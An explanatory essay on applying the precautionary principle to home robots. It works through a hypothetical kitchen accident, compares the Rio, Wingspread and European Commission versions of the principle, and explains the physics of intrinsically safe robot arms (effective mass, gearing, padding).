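# The Precautionary Principle in Robot Design: Safe Bodies, Safe Decisions and Built-in Rules of Conduct

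## Robots, the harm they can do and three places for a safeguard

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, is the idea that a threat of serious harm can justify protective measures before science has established what causes the harm or how likely it is. Robot designers face similar uncertainty when they build a machine that will move among people but don't yet know how often it will hurt someone. They can put safeguards in roughly three places: the robot's body, the way its software selects actions, and rules of conduct, which may apply to the builders or be programmed into the robot. This grouping is only a way to organize the measures, and some fit more than one category.

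### An accident in a kitchen

One example is a robot that helps an older woman in her flat. It has a wheeled base, one arm with a gripper, and cameras at about the height of her head. She tells it what she wants, and it fetches, carries and tidies.

One day after lunch she is still sitting at the kitchen table, with a tea towel over her forearm, and she asks the robot to clear the plates. The vision software labels the towel and the forearm together as a heap of cloth. Since the software has registered no person there, it picks the shortest path to the far plate, which runs through the heap. The robot's arm swings out, and its metal wrist breaks her forearm.

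The robot made a wrong identification, chose a bad action, moved its arm and hit her. We can look for safeguards by working backwards from the blow. If the arm had been light, slow and padded, she might have had a bruise or no injury at all. This protection works however wrong the software is, and it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the tea towel. An intrinsically safe body is one whose mass, speed, force, shape and flexibility limit injury in this way.

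The software could have caught its mistake earlier. A robot that estimates how reliable its labels are might have rated its label for the heap as doubtful and asked the woman about it before reaching. A separate check on each proposed movement might have slowed the arm near any chair where someone had been sitting a minute before. These measures aim at safe cognitive behaviour, meaning perception, planning and decision-making that keep the robot's actions within safe limits even when its information is poor.

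A rule of conduct could have worked at the same moment or much sooner. A rule built into the robot might forbid it to reach across an occupied table without announcing the movement and waiting for an answer. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics made rules of this sort famous. A rule for the builders, applied a year before the lunch, might forbid them to sell a table-clearing function until they had tested it on hands and arms under cloth.

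How much protection the three safeguards provide depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each misses one dangerous situation in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, all three miss at once in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in a million. But a check that looks for people and a built-in rule about people both rely on the cameras, and neither works when the software fails to detect a person. If those two always fail together, all three miss in one case in ten thousand, which is a hundred times more often. The padded arm does not depend on detection, but padding on the wrist does little when the gripper holds a bread knife, and an arm too weak to break a bone may be too weak to lift a full saucepan.

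### Hazard, risk and ignorance

The kitchen machine is a robot under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, which *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adopts. ISO defines a robot as a powered mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that has a degree of autonomy and moves within its environment to perform intended tasks. Autonomy here means the robot's ability to perform those tasks without human intervention, based on its current state and what it senses, and has nothing to do with free will. The definition excludes chatbots and voice assistants because they have no body, and 3D printers because they follow a preset program regardless of what happens around them.

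A hazard is anything that could cause harm: the moving arm, a hot pan in the gripper, the battery. Harm is the injury or damage itself, in this case the broken forearm. Safety engineers then usually speak of risk, which they work out by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The calculation needs numbers, and whether anyone has the numbers is what separates three situations:

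- **Risk**, in the strict sense, means that the designer knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
- **Uncertainty** means that the designer can name the outcomes but not their probabilities. The arm may hit her, and nobody can say whether to expect it once in a thousand hours or once in a million.
- **Ignorance** means that some outcomes have not occurred to anybody. Before the accident, the design team had never thought about tea towels.

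(Examples of ignorance spoil themselves, since naming an outcome turns it into a case of uncertainty.)

Prevention means acting against a harm whose causes and likelihood are known well enough to estimate, and hardly anyone objects to it in principle. Precaution means acting under uncertainty or ignorance. Which one a robot calls for depends a good deal on how it works inside.

### How a spoken request becomes a movement

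Programmers used to write a robot's behaviour line by line, or an operator steered it from a distance. *Humanoid robots are coming*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that in the past few years engineers have become able to give a robot a goal and leave it to find the movements. A learned policy makes this possible. A policy is a rule that determines the robot's next action from what it senses, and a learned policy is one that the robot acquires from data.

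A common type is the vision-language-action model. Developers usually start with a neural network already trained on a very large collection of pictures and text, which links the word "plate" to the look of plates. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work, often controlled by a person. Each recording pairs the camera images and the instruction with the movement commands sent to the robot. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its output is close to those commands.

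In the kitchen, the software cuts each camera image into small patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers. It converts the words of the woman's request into similar lists. The network processes all of them together and, in a typical design, produces a handful of numbers as output: how far to move the gripper forwards, sideways and up, how far to turn it about three axes, and whether to open or close it. Ordinary control software translates these into commands for the motors. A fraction of a second later there is a new image, and the cycle repeats. Written compactly,

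a_t = π(o_t, ℓ)

where o_t stands for what the cameras and joint sensors register at time t, ℓ for the request, a_t for the movement and π for the policy.

This has two consequences for safety. First, such a model may not label the heap as cloth in a separate step. The wrong identification and the bad choice of action can both lie somewhere inside π, which makes the accident harder to trace than the chain above suggests. Second, nobody can write down beforehand what the robot will do. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless static, but the number of real kitchens, in every light and state of untidiness, is still far beyond any test programme. Each movement also changes the next image, so a small early difference can grow into a quite different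 course of action. A tester can run the model on any scene she chooses, but she can't test every scene or work out the remaining results by reading the code.

Developers are working to improve how the models represent physics. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that they are now combining vision-language-action models with world models, which predict how a scene will develop, and that this makes robots perform more reliably when their surroundings change. That may well reduce accidents. But the predictions are also learned, so they are no easier to list.

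The maker of the policy may not have had a robot in mind. Hindustan Times describes Astra, a large language model from OpenAI that was not designed for the physical world but can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm and given the robot's video. One firm could then build the body and another the model that controls it, possibly without either firm testing the two together.

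### The fenced arm and the home

Factory robots pose a much more familiar problem. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's association, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. A typical welding arm repeats one path all day inside a fence, and opening the gate stops it. It can kill someone inside the fence, such as a worker repairing or reprogramming it. But engineers know where the arm will go and how hard it can hit, and they have decades of accidents to study, so most of their safety work is prevention.

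A fence would not work in the woman's flat, because the robot has to be near her to do its job. People move the furniture, grandchildren visit, and nobody in the household has had safety training. Switching the robot off does not remove every hazard either. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that a robot still affects the space it stands in after it is switched off, and one left in the hallway is a hazard for a person with a walking frame. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), accepts that AI-driven autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex and more necessary.

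People in the robotics industry disagree about whether homes are among the easier or harder places for robots to work. Hindustan Times expects early robots to do low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home, because doing a task once is far easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. Investors and founders told Sifted, a news site that covers start-ups, that robots safe enough for messy places like homes were still years away. Both could be right. A badly folded shirt matters less than a stopped production line, so a home robot can be less reliable and still be worth selling, but it has to meet a higher standard of safety.

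### How many robots are out there

Simple household robots are already common. In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics reported sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, up 37 per cent, most of them domestic machines for the mass market. A robot vacuum cleaner weighs little and stays on the floor. Robots like the one in the kitchen, with arms and enough reach to hurt someone, are much rarer. The best available counts are for humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape.

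Those counts differ a lot. For 2025, the federation reports about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold, the research firm Omdia more than 13,000 shipped (Fortune, 2026), and the research firm IDC (2026) more than 18,000. The federation's figure is lower partly because it includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres and relies on a sample of suppliers that it does not scale up to the whole industry. For the first half of 2026 alone, Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic, 2026) cites another estimate of about 19,100.

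Very few of these robots do housework. In Counterpoint's breakdown for those six months, entertainment, performance, data production and research accounted for more than 60 per cent of shipments, service and guidance for roughly 19 per cent, manufacturing for 13 per cent and logistics for 5 per cent. That leaves at most about 3 per cent for all other uses, including in homes.

The home projects are small or have yet to start. The American company 1X (2026) says it sold out its first year's production of NEO, a humanoid for the home, in five days, with more than 10,000 units sold. When it opened its factory in April 2026, it said the first customer shipments were still planned for later that year. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that in Wuhan, Hubei Giga World Robot announced a free trial of 100 humanoids in ordinary households, to begin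 in the third quarter of 2026. Tau Robotics, a Californian start-up, has eight humanoids cleaning homes in San Francisco. According to TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* (2026), they have completed almost 100 cleanings in about 160 hours, with human operators guiding them live through the robots' cameras.

NEO also relies on people for much of its work, and its design combines all three kinds of safeguard. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, published by SMARTmania, describes a 30-kilogram robot with a soft body in a knitted suit. Owners can mark rooms that it must not enter, and 1X has initially blocked all cooking. For chores the robot has not learned, an employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over by appointment. In an early trial by a journalist, a person controlled every movement, and the robot still nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

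Even if all of Tau's cleanings, rounded to a hundred, had passed without an injury, they would exclude only injury rates above about 3 per cent per visit at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At a true rate of 3 per cent, a hundred visits would still pass without an injury about one time in twenty (0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.048). In a home with a weekly visit, that rate would mean an injury or two each year. To exclude rates above one in 100,000, the company would need some 300,000 visits without an injury, so it would have to put a great many robots into homes before it could learn the probability from experience. Even this calculation is generous because it treats every visit as alike. And since people were guiding the robots, the record would be weak evidence about the software on its own.

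### Builders, machines and moral agents

Arguments about robot ethics often treat three separate questions as one. The first is how people should behave when they design, make, sell and use robots. The second is how robots should behave, for instance what a robot should refuse to do at a kitchen table. The third is whether a robot could be a moral agent, something that acts on reasons it understands and can deserve blame.

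Causal and moral responsibility are easy to confuse. Araiza-Illan and colleagues note that people tend to respond to a machine that moves on its own and seems to pursue goals as if it were a social being. The woman with the broken forearm may well be angry with the robot. On their account, though, a robot can be responsible only in the causal sense, as this one was when its arm broke the bone. Moral responsibility stays with people, in this case whoever chose the arm's speed, tested the vision software or decided the product was ready to sell.

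Only the questions about builders and about robot behaviour matter for precaution. A speed limit protects a person's forearm even if the robot understands nothing. Whether a robot reliably detects that it is about to reach across a person is a question of competence, even if applying some rules of conduct takes the kind of judgement that moral agents have. Engineers can test that competence, within the limits already described, without deciding whether the robot could deserve blame.

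## What the precautionary principle asks of a robot designer

The maker of the kitchen robot has to choose the arm's speed before anyone knows how often the arm will hit someone. Lawmakers developed the precautionary principle for similar decisions about air pollution and toxic chemicals, but they never agreed on one wording. Bourguignon's (2015) briefing for members of the European Parliament, *The precautionary principle*, traces the principle to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, of German air-pollution law in the 1970s.

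The precautionary principle grew out of bad experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that the material caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Nearly everyone wants to avoid repeating that mistake, but how much a robot designer must do to avoid it depends on which version of the principle she adopts.

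### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. They can still decline to act for other reasons, such as excessive cost, and the principle applies to them only as far as their capabilities allow. The declaration is also non-binding.

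Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and agreed on a more demanding version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautions when an activity threatens harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. The harm no longer has to be serious. The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. The decision must be open and democratic, involve the people it may affect, and consider every alternative, including not going ahead. The statement covers companies and individuals as well as governments, but it has no legal force.

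The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is guidance for officials. They can invoke the principle only after they have identified a possible harmful effect and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk society will accept. Doing nothing, funding research and warning the public can all be legitimate responses.

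The guidance doesn't change the law, but the precautionary principle has legal force in the European Union. Bourguignon cites a 2002 judgment that treats it as a general principle of EU law and gives health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. Lawyers still dispute the principle's status in international law.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions of the precautionary principle share three elements: a harm, some uncertainty about it, and an action. It helps to add a fourth, how strongly the principle requires the action.

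| Version | Threat | State of knowledge | Response | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio (United Nations) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures | States may not use uncertainty as a reason for delay |
| Wingspread (Science and Environmental Health Network) | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Precautions, with proof of safety from the proponent | Everyone should act |
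| European Commission | An identified effect that may breach the chosen level of protection | Evaluation done, risk still unclear | Anything from research to a ban, subject to conditions | Authorities decide case by case |

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall reduces the principle to a sentence with three blanks: evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T calls for a remedy more potent than R. One robot maker might count a single laboratory trial in which the arm failed to notice a covered limb as enough evidence, set T at a bruise and R at a warning label, and so lower the arm's speed limit after that trial. Another might wait for a reported injury and respond only to threats of permanent disability. Both could claim to follow the precautionary principle, so a customer would learn very little from that claim alone.

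### Weak, strong and burden-shifting versions

A weak version of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Suppose an engineer proposes slowing a robot's arm whenever a person is nearby, and her manager objects that no data show the arm hurting anyone. The weak version is enough to answer that objection. It does not help her if the manager objects instead that a slow robot takes an hour to clear a table and nobody will buy it.

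A strong version of the principle requires action against an uncertain threat. The manager must do something about the arm, though not necessarily what the engineer proposed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Wingspread as stronger than Rio for this reason.

The Wingspread statement also shifts the burden of proof. The manager has to show that the arm is safe, instead of the engineer having to show that it is dangerous. In the most extreme interpretation Bourguignon describes, regulation is required until someone proves that there is no hazard at all. No arm strong enough to lift a saucepan could pass that test. However, Bourguignon reports that most experts do not think the principle calls for any specific measure, such as a ban or a reversed burden of proof.

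The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a reversed burden of proof need not mean proving absolute safety. The proponent has to reach some threshold, and the choice of threshold greatly affects how much testing is needed. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that the robot injures someone on fewer than one visit in a thousand. About 3,000 visits without an injury would be enough, which is thirty weeks of weekly visits to a hundred homes. If the regulator wants fewer than one in 100,000, testing in the same hundred homes would take almost 58 years. All those visits would expose people to the arm whose safety is in doubt.

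Some safety claims are quicker to prove than others. A maker can use a bench test to measure the greatest force a robot's arm can exert. That maximum limits how badly the arm can hurt someone, even if nobody knows how often it will. A burden of proof therefore gives designers a reason to prefer safeguards they can demonstrate before sale.

The burden of proof affects what companies try to find out. Alessandra Arcuri argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may deliberately avoid looking for dangers. She suggests sharing the burden, so that those who want to restrict an activity provide some evidence of serious harm and those who want to pursue it provide information about what it does. For a home robot, the maker's share could mean handing over test records that its critics don't have.

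In Europe, who bears the burden of proof depends on the product. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before they can sell, while for most other products consumers or their associations must demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. Authorities may place the burden on a producer in a particular case, but they may not extend this to all products.

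### Conditions on the response

The European Commission attaches five conditions to precautionary measures. These conditions apply to risk management in general, so uncertainty is no reason to ignore them.

Proportionality means matching the measure to the level of protection society has chosen. The measure must not aim at zero risk, which hardly ever exists. A total ban can be excessive, though it is sometimes the only adequate response. Authorities should first consider milder measures that protect people equally well, such as reduced exposure or provisional limits. 1X's initial block on cooking by its home robot NEO resembles a provisional limit. It keeps the robot away from hot pans but still lets it tidy the living room.

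Non-discrimination means treating comparable cases equally unless there are objective grounds for treating them differently. The European Commission rules out arbitrary distinctions based on where a product comes from or how it is made. A lower speed limit for robots from one country would need a reason other than their origin. The case is less clear if a regulator is stricter with a learned policy than with hand-written software in the same arm. That looks like a distinction by method of production, but a tester can inspect written rules in a way that she can't inspect a trained network, and this difference seems objective enough to justify the stricter treatment.

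Consistency means that a measure should resemble those already in force in equivalent areas where the data are complete. For a home robot, it is hard to decide which areas are equivalent. Treating it like a factory arm would require a fence, but people don't spend their daily lives beside factory arms. A bread knife is a household object that people accept with very few safeguards despite some injuries, and treating the robot the same way would call for equally little protection, but a knife does not move by itself.

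The fourth condition is to compare the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, over the short and the long term. The comparison covers more than money, and the European Commission gives the protection of health more weight than economic considerations. That priority helps when a company objects to the price of padding, but not when either choice could harm someone's health. If the robot stays off the market, for example, the older woman carries her own plates and may fall.

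Measures are also subject to review. They last as long as the data are inadequate and the risk seems too high, so their duration depends on research rather than a fixed date, and someone has to do that research. Randall similarly wants a remedy to both protect people and produce evidence. A slow arm with a recorder could do both, whereas a ban on home robots would protect people but yield no data from homes.

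### Sorting prevention from precaution

A heavy robot arm that can crush a hand calls for prevention. Engineers can measure the arm's force and set a limit below what a hand can withstand. They will probably add a safety margin, as toxicologists do when they divide the dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100, to protect people.

The European Commission treats such a margin as ordinary prudence within risk assessment rather than as precaution. Precaution applies when the data are too poor for margins to work. Without an estimate of the probability that a learned policy will mistake a forearm for cloth, an engineer can't halve it as she could a known force.

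A learned policy calls for precaution in a new household because no test included that home's furniture, lighting and habits. Good results in one home are weak evidence about the next. Results from the same home can also become outdated, since a software update may replace the policy under which the robot went a year without injuring anyone.

The kitchen accident involves both. Engineers know a good deal about what happens when metal hits a forearm, but nobody knew how often the software would fail to recognise one. The designer can treat the force of the blow as a matter of prevention and the misidentification as a matter of precaution, and she can start work on the first before finishing the second.

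A child's attachment to a robot is harder to classify. If a four-year-old spends every afternoon with a robot that talks and plays, over the years it might make her more confident, take the place of friends or have no lasting effect. People don't know how likely each outcome is, and they also disagree about whether a strong attachment is a harm. Bourguignon uses the term "ambiguity" for cases where people disagree about what a risk consists of and how much it matters.

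Any harm might also take years to appear. The European Commission wants authorities to consider effects that surface ten or twenty years later, because they can reduce the risk only during the exposure. That is a reason to act in the child's early years. But there is so little evidence that a long-term study, advice to parents or a limit on hours seems more appropriate than a ban.

Bourguignon includes dangers that nobody has thought of, since precaution can reduce the impact of surprises. The European Commission seems to leave them out, because it requires an identified effect. Whether a danger counts as identified depends largely on how broadly a team describes the effect. Nobody had identified "injury through a tea towel" before the accident, but any competent team would have identified "the arm hits a person whom the software has missed", and that broader description would have allowed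 them to act in time.

However, a description can be too broad. "Something may go wrong" applies to every machine. David Resnik's version of the principle, also in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls for reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. A plausible threat need not be probable, but it needs the support of scientific arguments, such as a precedent or a good fit with what is already known. The threat that the robot will fail to detect a person is clearly plausible, because vision software is known to make such errors. It is not plausible that the kitchen robot will come to resent its owner, because nobody has described how this machine could.

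### How the principle came into robotics

Roboticists took up the principle in 2006, when the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) held a workshop on ethics in Genoa. The result was Veruggio (2006), in *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, with contributions from more than 50 scientists and technologists. The document concentrates on the people who design, make and use robots and leaves the ethics of the machines themselves aside. (The European Parliament later put precaution into its 2017 charter on robotics.)

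Veruggio observes that people already rely on machines for their safety and health, and he advises professionals who work on sensitive technologies to apply the precautionary principle. He then quotes only the first sentence of the Wingspread principle, leaving out the burden of proof, the open process and the study of alternatives, which are the parts that would demand most of a manufacturer. Veruggio and Operto (2006) quote the same sentence in *Roboethics*, a journal article about the same project. The roadmap refers readers to Rio and the European Commission but doesn't mention that the three versions of the principle differ.

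Veruggio lists several rules as deriving from the principle: non-instrumentalisation (not treating people merely as means), non-discrimination, informed consent and equity, a sense of reciprocity, and data protection. Veruggio does not explain how they derive from it, and the reasoning is hard to reconstruct.

One way to check is to suppose researchers knew exactly how often the robot breaks a bone. The woman would still be entitled to hear the figure and refuse the robot, so informed consent can't depend on uncertainty. Data protection doesn't depend on it either, because a robot with cameras in a bedroom certainly collects private images, and its owner still has a claim to privacy. Non-instrumentalisation and reciprocity are about respect between people, and they don't follow in any obvious way from a concern with uncertain harm.

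Precaution has some links to the rules on informed consent, privacy and non-discrimination, but they are better understood as separate duties that are compatible with it. The Wingspread statement requires an informed process that includes the people a decision may affect, which is fairly close to informed consent, but the roadmap leaves out that sentence. Nobody can be sure how thieves or advertisers would use stolen footage of someone's home, so precaution is an extra reason to collect less of it. The European Commission's conditions also include non-discrimination, but there it concerns how products are treated. Elsewhere, Veruggio lists all three rules among the general principles of roboethics without deriving them from anything.

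The passage ends with a warning from G. Tamburrini that "precaution should not produce paralysis of science and technology". The concern is reasonable, since critics accuse the principle of forbidding everything, but the warning doesn't help a designer tell caution from paralysis. The roadmap could have borrowed the European Commission's conditions, which at least give her some questions to ask.

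### Limits, recorders and serial numbers

The roadmap's practical advice comes much later, in its chapter on humanoids, and doesn't mention the precautionary principle. Veruggio recommends that standards committees set up working groups on technical and legal rules for commercial robots. He says operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly. Robots should carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box and have identification and serial numbers, as cars do. He also recommends keys to prevent illegal use and encryption of sensitive data.

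The limit on autonomy is the most precautionary of these because a lack of assurance is enough to trigger it, even if nobody has been injured. Taken literally, it would give the operator grounds to limit a home robot all the time, since nobody can guarantee that a learned policy will behave correctly in a home. The rule therefore needs a threshold, such as a speed limit that applies whenever the robot's own estimate of its reliability falls below a set value. It also needs an operator, who in a factory is a trained worker but in the flat may be an untrained person with half a second to react.

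A recorder does not protect the first person who gets hurt, but it can provide the new evidence needed to review precautionary measures. To be useful with a learned policy, it would have to store the camera images, the request, the movement commands and the exact version of the software. Investigators could then run the same policy on the same images and see whether small changes, such as removing the towel, alter the movement. They still might not find out why the policy produced that path. The recording would also show the woman at lunch, so a more complete record makes data protection harder.

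EUR-Lex mentions withdrawal from the market as one possible precautionary measure. A company can recall faulty robots only if it knows which ones they are, and identification numbers help it find them. A number on the body is not enough, since two robots from the same production line may run different policies.

Veruggio listed unpredictable behaviour resulting from machine learning as a problem for robots in the home as early as 2006. He expected robot toys to become companions to children, and even a "friend" or "brother" to an only child, which he counted as a benefit. But he also listed attachment problems among the psychological risks of humanoids. He recommended that psychologists monitor the effects of robot toys on children. This response is mild, but it suits a case where the same attachment may turn out to be good or bad.

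### One robot, three verdicts

Suppose a company wants to start selling the kitchen robot next spring. The robot did well in laboratory tests, and a hundred supervised visits passed without an injury, but one engineer worries about limbs under cloth. She tells her managers they can either slow the arm whenever someone is in the room, which costs little, or postpone the sale for a year of trials.

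The Rio principle covers states and environmental damage, so strictly it doesn't apply to a company whose robot might injure a customer. If we apply it by analogy, a broken arm at her customers' age is serious damage, so the managers can't reject the slow robot arm just because there are no accidents on record. They can reject the year of trials if they find it isn't cost-effective. If the worst likely injury were a bruise, the principle would not require even the slow robot arm.

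Under the Wingspread statement, a bruise is enough harm to require precautions. The company must also show that the robot is safe, and a hundred visits are very little evidence of that because they can't rule out an injury on one visit in fifty. The company would have to involve older people and their carers in the decision and consider other ways of clearing a table, including a trolley or a paid helper. The year of trials would be hard to avoid and might well be too short.

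A regulator following the European Commission's approach would first ask for an evaluation of the engineer's worry. If the risk remained unclear, the regulator could act but wouldn't have to. It might allow sales on condition that the arm moves slowly and a recorder collects data, then relax or tighten the speed limit as results come in. Before ordering a year's delay, it would have to consider the people who would go without help during that year.

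The slow arm is acceptable under all three because it is cheap and the injury it guards against is serious. The three differ when protection is expensive or the harm is slight.

The verdicts differ more if the company also sells the robot as a companion for children. Rio gives little guidance, even by analogy, because nobody knows whether a child's attachment to a robot does serious damage. The European Commission's approach would support a study and advice to parents, with a limit on hours of use if early results were bad. Wingspread puts the burden of proof on the company, which could not meet it for at least twenty years if the worry is about effects that take that long to appear.

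## Intrinsically safe bodies: mass, speed and flexibility

A company can limit the speed of the kitchen robot's arm in software, by commanding the motor to turn slowly, or in hardware, by choosing a motor and gears that can't turn any faster. The arm moves the same way in normal use, but if the software fails, an arm with only a software limit can swing at full speed. A hardware limit still holds when the software fails, so only the hardware limit contributes to an intrinsically safe body.

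### Design first, then guards, then warnings

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine design, uses a broader term, inherently safe design. In a draft revision, ISO (2025) defines this as a measure that eliminates hazards, or reduces their risks, by changing the machine's design or operating characteristics "without the use of guards or protective devices". The term also covers such things as a clear view of the working area, but limits on force, mass and speed are among the examples. (The 2010 edition remains in force. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, voters rejected this draft and an earlier one, and a third came out in August 2026.)

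The engineer has to reduce risk in a fixed order. She changes the design first. If that can't reduce the risk enough, she adds guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the machine. She then describes any remaining risk in warnings and instructions. For the kitchen robot, she would start with a light, padded arm, then add a system that stops the arm near people, and last write a leaflet telling the woman to keep her forearms off the table.

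ISO chose this order because features of the machine itself are likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed safeguards can fail, people sometimes defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) gave the same reason in almost the same words, so the ranking is much older than robots with learned policies. Features of the machine can still fail, since padding can tear and an owner may forget to put a washable cover back on.

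The draft also warns engineers not to infer a low risk from a lack of accidents. A new home robot usually has no accidents on record, and an intrinsic limit is most useful in that situation. A cap on the arm's energy works even if nobody foresaw what would set the arm swinging, but the designer must know how a swinging arm can injure a person. The cap may do nothing about an injury that nobody has thought of, such as a burn when a light arm tips hot soup into someone's lap.

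### How gears add mass

A moving object of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy

E = ½mv²

Doubling the mass of a moving body doubles its kinetic energy, and doubling its speed quadruples it. A 4-kilogram mass has 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and 8 joules at 2 metres per second.

For a robot arm, m is the effective mass, not the weighed mass. It measures how strongly the arm resists a sudden change of speed at the point and in the direction of the impact. Some of it comes from the links, the rigid sections between the joints, and the motors can add a surprising amount because of their gears.

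Small electric motors spin fast but turn weakly, so robot makers usually put gears between motor and joint. With a gear ratio of N, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets N times the motor's torque, or turning force, apart from friction. Let J be the inertia of the motor's spinning part, the rotor, meaning its resistance to changes in spin. When the joint turns at a rate ω, the rotor turns at Nω, and its energy is

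½J(Nω)² = ½(N²J)ω²

Someone pushing on the arm therefore meets a reflected inertia of N²J instead of J. The robot's hand, at a distance r from the joint, moves at v = rω, so the rotor adds an effective mass of N²J/r² there.

If a motor's rotor has a moment of inertia of 0.0001 kg m² and the hand is half a metre from the joint, a gear ratio of 100 makes the rotor add 0.0001 × 100² ÷ 0.5² = 4 kilograms to the effective mass at the hand. With a ratio of 10, the same rotor adds 0.04 kilograms. The rotor itself may weigh about half a kilogram.

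The smaller ratio makes the arm weaker. If the motor produces 0.2 newton metres, a ratio of 100 gives 20 newton metres at the joint, enough to hold about 4 kilograms at the hand if we ignore friction and the arm's own weight. With a ratio of 10, the arm can hold about 400 grams, slightly less than the weight of a mug of tea. The designer can fit a stronger motor, but it will be heavier and its rotor will have more inertia.

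The smaller gear ratio also removes a natural speed limit. A motor that can reach 6,000 revolutions per minute moves the hand at about 3 metres per second through a ratio of 100. Through a ratio of 10, it could move the hand at 31 metres per second if the arm had enough room to accelerate. A real arm would reach the end of its range of motion long before then, but the gears no longer limit its speed. If the limit has to hold when the software fails, the designer needs to build another one into the hardware, for example by using a motor wound to spin slowly.

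### What the person's body adds

How much of the energy reaches bone and flesh depends on whether the person can move away. Engineers often model a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the flesh and bone at the point of contact. If m_R is the effective mass of the robot, m_H that of the body part, K the stiffness of the spring and v the speed of approach, then

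μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

F_max = v √(μK)

Here μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses, and F_max is the peak force. The energy that compresses the tissue is ½μv².

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, considers collisions in which the robot and the body part differ greatly in mass. When the robot is far heavier, the safe speed depends mainly on the person's effective mass and tissue stiffness. The robot's kinetic energy can be much greater than the tissue could absorb, because most of that energy stays in the robot as it keeps moving. A body part far heavier than the robot hardly moves, and nearly all the energy transferred goes into the tissue. The review also notes that a robot can lower its effective mass by choosing its posture, which lets it move faster for the same risk. If software chooses the posture, however,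 this protection depends on the software choosing well.

A robot arm's effective mass also depends on what it carries. *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics*, a paper from June 2026, gives the estimate that an ISO specification uses for robots working beside people: half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the mass of the load. For an arm with 6 kilograms of moving parts, a 3-kilogram saucepan doubles the effective mass from 3 kilograms to 6, and the maker has no control over which saucepan the household chooses. The estimate also leaves out the gear ratio, so it is the same for an arm whose motors add 4 kilograms to the effective mass and another whose motors add 40 grams.

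### Ways to soften an arm and what they cost

Lighter links are the most obvious improvement, and they work best with lower gearing. Suppose the links contribute 1 kilogram at the hand. The effective mass is then 5 kilograms with the high gear ratio and 1.04 kilograms with the low one. For a collision with a free head of 4 kilograms, the formula gives a peak force about 39 per cent lower, compared with the 79 per cent cut in effective mass. But thin, light links tend to bend and vibrate, so the gripper takes longer to settle and may miss a small target.

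Padding reduces the force of a collision by lowering the combined stiffness, K. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), uses a stiffness of roughly 100,000 newtons per metre for the upper jaw and a breaking force of about 660 newtons. If an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms hits the upper jaw of a 4-kilogram head at 2 metres per second, the simple model gives a force of about 890 newtons, enough to break the bone. Padding that cuts the combined stiffness to a quarter halves the force to about 450 newtons.

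To do that, the padding has to compress by more than 13 millimetres, and a real pad must be thicker still because foam can't shrink to nothing. A thick pad makes it harder to reach between glasses on a shelf, and it can dull the robot's sense of touch if the sensors lie underneath. *SkinAxis*, published in September 2026, aims to balance touch sensitivity and protection. Its impact test swings a small commercial arm, first bare and then covered with each soft skin, into a device about as stiff as a human head, and compares the peak force and the energy that gets through.

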